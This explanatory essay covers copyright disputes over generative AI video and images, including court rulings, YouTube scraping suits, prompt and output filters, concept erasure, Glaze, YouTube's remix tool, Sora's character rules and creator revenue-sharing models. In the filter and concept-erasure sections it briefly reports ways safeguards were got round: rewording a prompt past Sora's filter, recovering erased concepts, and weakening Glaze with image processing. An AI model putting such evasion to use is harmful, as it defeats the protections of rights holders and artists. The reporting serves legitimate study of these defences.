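ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, faced similar complaints after it released the video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users quickly posted generated clips of studio characters and of a rooftop fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop, and the Motion Picture Association accused it of using American works on a massive scale. ByteDance said it would strengthen its safeguards.

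A letter like this doesn't settle whether a toolmaker is liable, and under *Cox* receiving one isn't enough to make it liable. But a judge has less reason to compare a company with Cox if it ignores specific warnings, while a company that adds filters can say it discouraged infringement. Any claim over the use of Cruise's or Pitt's face would belong to that actor.

### YouTube creators and scraped videos

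YouTube creators have sued ByteDance, Apple, Runway and Amazon, accusing the companies of downloading their videos to train AI. The plaintiffs in the ByteDance case include the company of Ethan and Hila Klein, who won the reaction-video case in 2017.

These suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. This claim is separate from ordinary infringement. YouTube's player fetches a video in pieces from temporary addresses, and YouTube scrambles some of the code that produces those addresses. It may also block a computer that requests too many videos. Downloading software can work out the scrambled code, and a scraper can keep switching IP addresses to avoid being blocked. The creators argue that getting around these measures is circumvention, like picking a lock.

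A circumvention claim suits small creators because it doesn't require an output that resembles their work, and they generally don't need to have registered their videos. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a creator with 500 scraped videos could ask for between $100,000 and $1.25 million.

The companies' best argument is that anyone can watch these videos without a password, so YouTube's measures control copying rather than access, and the law doesn't forbid bypassing a copy control for one's own use. The creators can reply that YouTube gives the public access to a stream in its player, not to the underlying file. The outcome may depend on technical details of how YouTube delivered videos at the time.

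In December 2025, OpenAI won an argument about a much weaker barrier, the robots.txt file. Many website owners use this file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but it can't stop them. Sookman (2025) reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* that Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring such a file isn't circumvention. The argument for circumvention is stronger with YouTube's scrambled code because a scraper has to do something to get past it.

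Fair use may not help a company that loses on this point. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that a claim for bypassing an access control doesn't depend on any later infringement. A company could therefore have a good fair use defense for its training and still owe money for how it got the videos.

Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the plaintiff would have a valid case if everything in the complaint were true. The judge hasn't found that the company downloaded a particular video, that YouTube's measures count as access controls or that thousands of other creators can join the suit. But the plaintiff gains the right to demand evidence, which is valuable when the main facts are in the company's files. A settlement also becomes more likely, because the company now faces the cost of producing that evidence.

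### Fair use and the market for the original

US judges have disagreed about whether training an AI tool on creators' works harms the market for those works. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on cases brought by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the toolmaker, but mainly because the authors offered so little evidence of harm.

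Neither decision gives Midjourney much protection for its outputs. The authors in *Bartz* didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies, and the evidence in *Kadrey* was that Meta's model wouldn't produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. The studios' complaint against Midjourney, by contrast, starts with pictures of their characters.

Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) concludes that market effect is likely to be the most important factor in generative AI cases. The creativity of the books and the copying of whole texts had little influence on either ruling. The paper also infers that a model with many uses is more likely to count as transformative than one with a narrow purpose. If so, a general video model is easier to defend than a LoRA trained only to imitate one filmmaker.

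The judges disagreed about market dilution. Even if a model never copies a particular book, it may help people produce so many competing books that the original sells fewer copies. Chhabria thought this harm could defeat fair use in many cases. Alsup thought the objection was no different from complaining that teaching children to write in school leads to more competing books.

Toolmakers have a reasonable objection to the dilution theory. Copy C and a thousand videos like it are probably lawful, so it seems odd to count their success as a legal harm. Rights holders answer that the lawsuit is about the toolmaker's unlicensed copying of the original, not the videos, and fair use requires a court to consider how that copying affects the original's market.

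Chhabria's theory makes sense where a toolmaker copies an author's work and sells a cheap substitute for it. The experiment in which readers preferred imitations from fine-tuned models suggests that this can happen, but it didn't measure sales. A documentary maker would need evidence that AI videos had taken her viewers, and that training on films like hers was part of the reason.

The next important ruling may come from Judge Stein in New York. In the authors' and news publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, each side has asked him to decide issues without a trial. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and the video company Runway asked to file a 35-page brief supporting OpenAI. They argue that generative AI increases human creativity and that the public benefits of training weigh strongly in favor of fair use.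 A group of copyright professors and a group of AI startups took the authors' side. Stein hadn't ruled on the motions by the end of October.

His decision won't bind the judges in California, but it could influence them, particularly if he explains what evidence of dilution is enough. He has also allowed claims about infringing outputs to proceed, so a ruling for OpenAI on training wouldn't necessarily end the case.

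### Rulings in China, Germany and Britain

Two Chinese cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, show how a company's liability can depend on what it does. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held a website directly liable for generating pictures of Ultraman on request with another company's model. The court ordered the website to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and prevent further copies. It didn't order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website hadn't trained the model.

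The second case, from Hangzhou, involved a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRAs on them and shared the results. The court treated the users as the ones who copied, but held the platform liable for contributing because the platform should have known about such an obvious infringement and could have prevented it. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2024. In the United States after *Cox*, showing that the platform should have known would not normally be enough.

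A Munich court went further in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that Europe's exception for text and data mining didn't permit them. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs, since OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. The judgment wasn't final, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

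A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. It had also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge ruled that it wasn't, because the model's weights didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about outputs that showed its watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

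The two European decisions conflict less than they seem to. In GEMA's case, the model had reproduced nine sets of lyrics nearly intact, while Getty was no longer pursuing any claim over infringing output. A model may well contain a copy of a famous song but not of an ordinary stock photograph. The courts also applied different laws.

Getty has since had more success in its separate case against Stability in California. AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of that case, including its copyright claims.

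## How filters, opt-outs and licenses try to prevent unauthorized copies

Toolmakers can prevent some unauthorized copies by filtering what users enter and what the tool produces, whereas takedown notices and lawsuits deal with copies that already exist. Platforms can also give people a permitted way to rework each other's videos, and some creators may agree to remixes in return for a share of the money.

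### Blocking names and rewriting prompts

The filter that uses the least computing power compares each prompt with a list of names and rejects any match before the tool generates anything. This stops the most obvious requests. But He, Huang and colleagues found that describing a character without naming it often produces that character, so even a complete list of names would do little against a user who is willing to write a description.

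A toolmaker can instead have a language model rewrite the prompt. If a user asks for "Darth Vader on a beach", the image model might receive "an armored villain on a beach". OpenAI used prompt rewriting in its image generator DALL-E 3, and Suno similarly converts musicians' names into genre tags. The user gets a picture instead of an error message. However, if the new prompt keeps too much of the description, the model may draw Darth Vader anyway.

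He and colleagues found that rewriting wasn't enough by itself and worked better together with a negative prompt, which tells the tool what to leave out. It replaces the empty prompt in the formula that image tools use to strengthen a prompt, where w is still the guidance scale:

estimate = ε(negative) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(negative)]

If the prompt is "plumber" and the negative prompt is "Mario", each step moves the picture toward a plumber and away from Mario. But the toolmaker has to know which characters to list, so the method works best for famous ones.

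### Checking uploads and results

A name filter would not have stopped Copy A, because its uploader had no need to mention the documentary. The toolmaker could have checked the footage instead. The best time to check is at upload, before AI has changed the footage, because an ordinary video fingerprint should still match the film. Matching becomes harder once the tool has replaced the presenter.

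Such a check needs a collection of registered works, which probably wouldn't include those of a filmmaker with a modest following. A match also doesn't show that the user lacks permission. Many of Higgsfield's customers rework their own advertisements, so its tool would have to let them through without accepting everyone who claims to own a clip. When OpenAI launched the second version of its video generator, Sora, it avoided this problem by not accepting video uploads, which also kept people from reworking their own footage.

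Checking the finished video can catch a copy regardless of how the user worded the prompt. OpenAI said it checked Sora's prompts and outputs, including several frames of each video and a transcript of the sound, for harmful material such as terrorist propaganda. Copyright infringement is harder to detect, because the same picture of a character may be lawful in a parody and unlawful on a T-shirt.

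In October 2025 OpenAI tightened Sora's filter for copyrighted material, and journalists soon found it both too strict and too lax. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that the app blocked requests for Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula, all in the public domain. In another test, 404 Media found that Sora blocked a request for footage of Nintendo's *Animal Crossing* by name but accurately recreated the game when the reporter reworded the request. These tests used only a handful of prompts, so they can't establish an error rate.

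Winnie the Pooh would be difficult for any filter because anyone in the United States may draw him as he appeared in the 1926 book, but Disney's later film version is still under copyright. The filter would have to tell the two versions apart to block infringing pictures without also blocking lawful ones.

Combining a prompt filter with an output check may help less than expected because a character too obscure for one list is probably missing from the other. If each missed 20% of infringing requests and their failures were independent, only 4% would get past both, but more will if they tend to miss the same requests. People can also avoid a company's filters entirely by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

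### Removing a concept from a model

A toolmaker can also change the model itself so that it no longer draws a particular character or style. Training a new model without the relevant works is expensive and may not help, since CommonCanvas-XL-C learned to draw Spider-Man without any official artwork.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues adjust a finished model instead. Their method needs only the name of the concept. They keep an unchanged copy of the model for reference and train the other copy until its estimate for a name such as "Van Gogh" becomes

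new ε(Van Gogh) = ε(no prompt) − η · [ε(Van Gogh) − ε(no prompt)]

where η sets the strength of the removal. The part in brackets is the effect the name used to have. The minus sign reverses it, so the prompt "Van Gogh" now steers the picture away from his style. Because the change is in the weights, a person who downloads the model can't just switch it off like a separate filter.

A model may still contain what it learned about a concept after that concept has supposedly been removed. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested several removal methods and recovered the erased concepts in every case without changing the model's weights. This suggests that the methods mostly break the link between a name and the concept it refers to. Removal can also affect related subjects, such as other painters with similar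 brushwork. It does little when a user uploads a picture or video, because the tool takes the expression from the upload.

### Altering artwork before publishing it

Artists don't have to wait for toolmakers to act. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that a model fine-tuned on it learns the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues explain the method in *Glaze* (2023). The program first creates a decoy, which is the same picture in a very different style. For a charcoal portrait, it might be an abstract painting. It then looks for a change to the original that will

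minimize |F(picture + change) − F(decoy)|²

while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. F stands for the list of numbers a model uses to represent a picture. People still see a charcoal portrait, but its numbers are now close to those of the abstract painting. If someone fine-tunes a model on many such pictures and asks for the artist's style, the result should look more like the decoy.

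In studies involving more than 1,000 artists, the researchers reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it. But in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools and found that simple, widely available image processing greatly weakened all three.

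The later result matters more to an artist deciding how far to trust Glaze, because a determined imitator will choose whichever countermeasure works. An imitator can also spend years trying new methods on a saved copy of a picture, and the artist can't improve the protection on that copy. Glaze may still be worth using because it is free and can frustrate a casual imitator.

Glaze would do little for the documentary maker because it targets models that learn an artist's style from many pictures. Copy A's uploader reworked a single film, and Copy B's uploader needed only her words and her narrator's voice.

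### YouTube's AI remix tool

Since late 2023, YouTube's Remix button has let users reuse video or sound from other people's Shorts. In May 2026, YouTube added Google's Gemini Omni model to Remix. According to YouTube (2026), users can now add prompts and pictures to an eligible Short, for example to give the scene a 1990s look or to appear next to a favorite creator. The context of the original video stays the same. The feature is free and offers something close to the re-rendering that creators complain about elsewhere.

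Unlike a disguised copy, each Omni remix links back to the original and carries a digital watermark and identifying metadata. On Shorts, YouTube places its AI label over the picture, where viewers are more likely to notice it than in a description. Uploaders cannot remove a label if YouTube is highly confident that AI made the video.

A creator can opt out of having her Shorts remixed. The marketing news site PPC Land explains that she has to open the video's settings in YouTube Studio on a desktop computer and choose "Allow only audio remixing". Other people can still reuse the sound. If she opts out after people have remixed the Short, YouTube deletes their remixes.

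People who use Omni probably have a license for what they do, unlike someone who downloads a clip and runs it through another company's tool. Under YouTube's terms of service, anyone who uploads a video allows other users to adapt it through YouTube's features. But if a Short includes an archive clip that belongs to someone else, that permission doesn't cover the clip.

In Digiday's *YouTube’s AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy*, Frank Poe, a lawyer for creators, warns that a person who posts a Gemini remix can't be sure it is free of other people's claims, and that Google offers no protection if someone complains. A user could follow YouTube's own prompts and still get a copyright strike.

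### The argument over opting out

The best argument for Omni is that people will rework popular videos anyway, and the tool makes them do it openly. Jacquie Kostuk of the advertising agency FUSE Create told Digiday that it puts generative AI in a "controlled, attribution-safe wrapper". A viewer who enjoys a remix can go straight to the original, which wasn't possible with the Mila Vasari videos. Jonathan Chanti, who runs Reign Maker Group, thinks remixing could give videos a longer life and a wider audience. An opt-out also makes far more videos available for remixing than an opt-in would, including those of creators who wouldn't mind remixes but never look at their settings.

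Donatas Smailys, chief executive of the creator marketing company Billo, says of the opt-out, "that's not consent." A creator who leaves the setting alone may approve of remixes, or may just as well not know the setting exists. Digiday reports that creators apparently have to change it separately for each Short. At 30 seconds each, changing it for 600 Shorts would take five hours.

The credit link also helps creators less if few people follow it. A remix can be so different from the original that viewers have no reason to look for the source, or so unpleasant that the original's creator wishes the link weren't there. Chanti sees benefits in remixing but worries about conflicts with sponsors. A company that paid to appear in a family video may not want its product in a stranger's joke about drugs.

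YouTube already lets outside companies train AI on a creator's videos only if the creator turns on a setting, introduced in December 2024. It could make Omni remixes opt-in too, though people would then have fewer videos to remix. A single opt-out for a whole channel, with a clear notice before the first remix, would answer much of the criticism while keeping the benefits.

The documentary maker has a fairly easy choice, because Omni remixes Shorts and her film is 12 minutes long. She could post a 30-second trailer as a Short and allow remixes, which would advertise the film if they attract attention.

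### Sora's rules on characters

OpenAI also started with an opt-out, but stopped using it for characters about a week after launching its Sora app, which let people generate short videos and share them in a feed like TikTok's. Just before the launch, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies their copyrighted material could appear in Sora videos unless they opted out. But the app wouldn't generate recognizable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

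Opting out also took a lot of work. Harvard Law School's *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) notes that rights holders couldn't ask for blanket protection and had to send individual requests to block particular characters or flag particular videos. The opt-out system had a weak legal basis too. US copyright law doesn't require owners to announce that they object to infringement, so a studio that ignored OpenAI's form had not licensed its work.

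OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025, and users quickly filled it with videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, including the option to block their use entirely. He said many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction". He also planned to share some of Sora's revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used, but he hadn't worked out how.

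Futurism's *Sora Losers* reports that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, publicly urged OpenAI to take "immediate and decisive action" against infringement. But Gizmodo reports that many users were annoyed because the new restrictions blocked the videos they most enjoyed making.

### The Disney agreement and the end of Sora

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make videos using any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The agreement also covered costumes, vehicles and settings, and Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later.

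The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Users could therefore have put a masked Darth Vader in a video, but could have shown Luke Skywalker only in animated or illustrated form. Disney owns the characters, but it doesn't automatically control the likenesses of the people who played them.

Six months earlier, Disney had sued Midjourney over pictures of many of the same characters. The two decisions are consistent if Disney objects to unlicensed use rather than to AI. The agreement could have helped the studios argue against fair use, because it looked like the start of a licensing market for their characters.

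However, Disney and OpenAI never finalized the deal, and no money changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026). Disney's announcement had said that the companies still needed to negotiate final agreements. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, and the partnership ended as well. Even the planned terms gave little indication of what a character license is worth. The deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

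Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the closure to Sora's heavy use of computing power at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. OpenAI didn't blame copyright. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing the model with a new company that develops AI video for filmmakers. The company's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says the two sides hadn't decided whether the company would get the model's weights. If the talks succeed, the company will need its own policy on characters.

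Disney kept one part of the plan, which was to bring fans' short videos about its characters to Disney+. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) describes an August 2026 partnership with TikTok to do this.

### What Sora users thought they owned

OpenAI's rules concerned characters, but many users cared more about their prompts. Shen and colleagues' study of Sora comments found that people accused each other of theft and saw a good prompt as valuable property. One commenter told another, "You should sell that prompt." The app encouraged remixing, but users still expected credit and didn't consider a remix fair just because the platform allowed it.

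The law gives users less protection than they seem to expect. A short prompt probably contains too little expression for copyright, so they are in roughly the same position as the documentary maker with Copy C.

Some commenters traded ways to get around the prompt filter, while others told people not to misuse real people's images. The researchers chose only videos with at least ten comments and left out very short comments, so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions.

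### How to divide the money

Altman promised to share revenue but did not say who should get how much. One option is to pay creators by how much material they contribute. The stock-image company Shutterstock does roughly this when it licenses pictures to AI developers and passes on part of the income. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* warns that people could submit large numbers of AI-made pictures to increase their share.

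Another option is to pay creators according to how much their work influences the results. A method called Data Shapley calculates what each person's work adds, averaged over every order in which people's work could have been added. Suppose a model trained on Ana's videos alone would earn $60, one trained on Ben's alone would earn $40, and one trained on both would earn $80. Ana's videos add $60 if they come first and $40 if they come second, so she gets the average, $50. Ben's add $40 or $20, so he gets $30.

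This is intuitively fair, but it takes a lot of computation. Twenty creators form more than a million combinations, and an exact calculation could require training a new model for each one. Faster approximations exist, though researchers still disagree about how well some of them work for large models.

### When a creator should agree to share

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) use game theory in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* to study how much a platform has to pay creators. In their model, the platform runs its own AI system and first decides what fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to pay out. Each creator then chooses how good to make her content and how much of it to share with the AI. Better content costs more to make.

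The AI can use only what creators share. Its quality is the total quality of the shared content multiplied by α, which measures how efficiently it uses that content. Viewers divide their attention between creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform divides the payout among creators in proportion to the total quality of the content each one shared.

The model leads to a simple rule. If a creator's quality is x, she gains by sharing when

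ρ > x / (x + R + α · S)

where R is the total quality of everyone else's content and S is the part of it they have shared. The right-hand side is the share of the audience she would have if she withheld her work. In other words, she should share only if the payout rate is higher than that audience share. A creator with a large audience has more to lose, because her work would strengthen a competitor that takes viewers from her.

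Suppose the documentary maker is one of ten creators, each with a quality of 10. The platform earns $15,000, α is 0.5, and the other nine have already agreed to let the AI remix their work. If she refuses, the AI has a quality of 45 and she gets 10/145 of the attention. If she agrees, the AI's quality rises to 50 and her share of the attention falls to 10/150, but she receives a tenth of the payout.

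| Her decision | From her own videos | From the payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $1,034 | $0 | $1,034 |
| Agree, 5% payout | $1,000 | $25 | $1,025 |
| Agree, 12% payout | $1,000 | $60 | $1,060 |

She should refuse at 5% and agree at 12%, because the break-even rate is about 6.9%. A creator who made half of all the content would need at least 40%. At 12%, agreeing would reduce her income from $6,000 to $5,300.

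Agreement by every creator doesn't prove that a deal is good for them. In the same example, if all ten creators refused, there would be no AI content and each would earn $1,500. At a 12% payout, the first to agree would earn about $1,514, so each has a reason to agree. But once all ten have agreed, each earns only $1,060. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes a sensible individual choice and ends up worse off.

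The model predicts that nobody will share if the platform pays nothing, and that everybody will if it pays out all the AI revenue. With many creators, a fairly small payout can be enough, because each risks losing only a small part of the audience. In the researchers' simulations, a more powerful AI system lowered the payout needed to get everyone to agree. But it raised the platform's most profitable payout, probably because better-paid creators produce more of the content that attracts viewers.

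These results depend on strong assumptions. The model describes each video by a single measure of quality, which it assumes the platform knows. It also assumes that only human-made content brings people to the platform, so AI remixes take a share of the existing audience without enlarging it. YouTube's announcement of Omni promised creators a link but no payment. In the example, that link would have to raise the documentary maker's income from her own videos by about 3.4% to make up for what she loses by agreeing.

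The assumption that the AI uses only shared work is the least realistic for most creators. If another company's tool can rework the film without the filmmaker's permission, refusing to share it protects much less of her audience.

### A bonus for videos that viewers want

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* studies a platform that doesn't control the AI tools and can't tell which videos are AI-generated. Creators choose between working by hand and using AI. Working by hand costs money but lets them make exactly the kind of video they have in mind, while AI is free but gives them a random result from the range the model tends to produce.

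A creator's income depends on how crowded her niche is:

income = (1 − γ) · (demand / supply)^α

Here γ is the platform's commission, and α sets how strongly crowding affects income. This α is unrelated to the one in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model. With a 40% commission and an α of 0.5, a video earns 1.2 units in a niche where demand is four times supply, and 0.3 units where supply is four times demand.

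Without intervention, most creators use AI. Subjects that are easy for AI to produce become overcrowded, others have too few videos, and viewers engage less. The paper's remedy is a fixed bonus for every video that earns more than a set amount, regardless of how its creator made it.

Suppose a handmade video for the underserved niche costs 0.8 units and earns 1.2, leaving a profit of 0.4. If an average AI video earns 0.6, the creator will use AI. If the platform then adds a bonus of 0.3 for videos that earn at least 1, the handmade video's profit rises to 0.7. If one AI video in ten also qualifies, the average for AI rises only to 0.63, so the creator does better working by hand.

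The paper finds that a well-chosen bonus can increase both the platform's profit and the supply of handmade videos, without any AI detector. However, it assumes that human and AI videos on the same subject are equally good, and it leaves out people who use AI as an assistant. It also cites a 2025 study by Luo, Manzoor and Yang in which creators did better with compensation but the platform earned most without it. Financial interest alone may therefore not lead a platform to start paying creators.

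The bonus also goes to popular work whether or not it is original. If Copy B earned enough, its uploader would collect the bonus for a script that someone else had researched. The documentary maker would get nothing if the copy kept her own film below the threshold.
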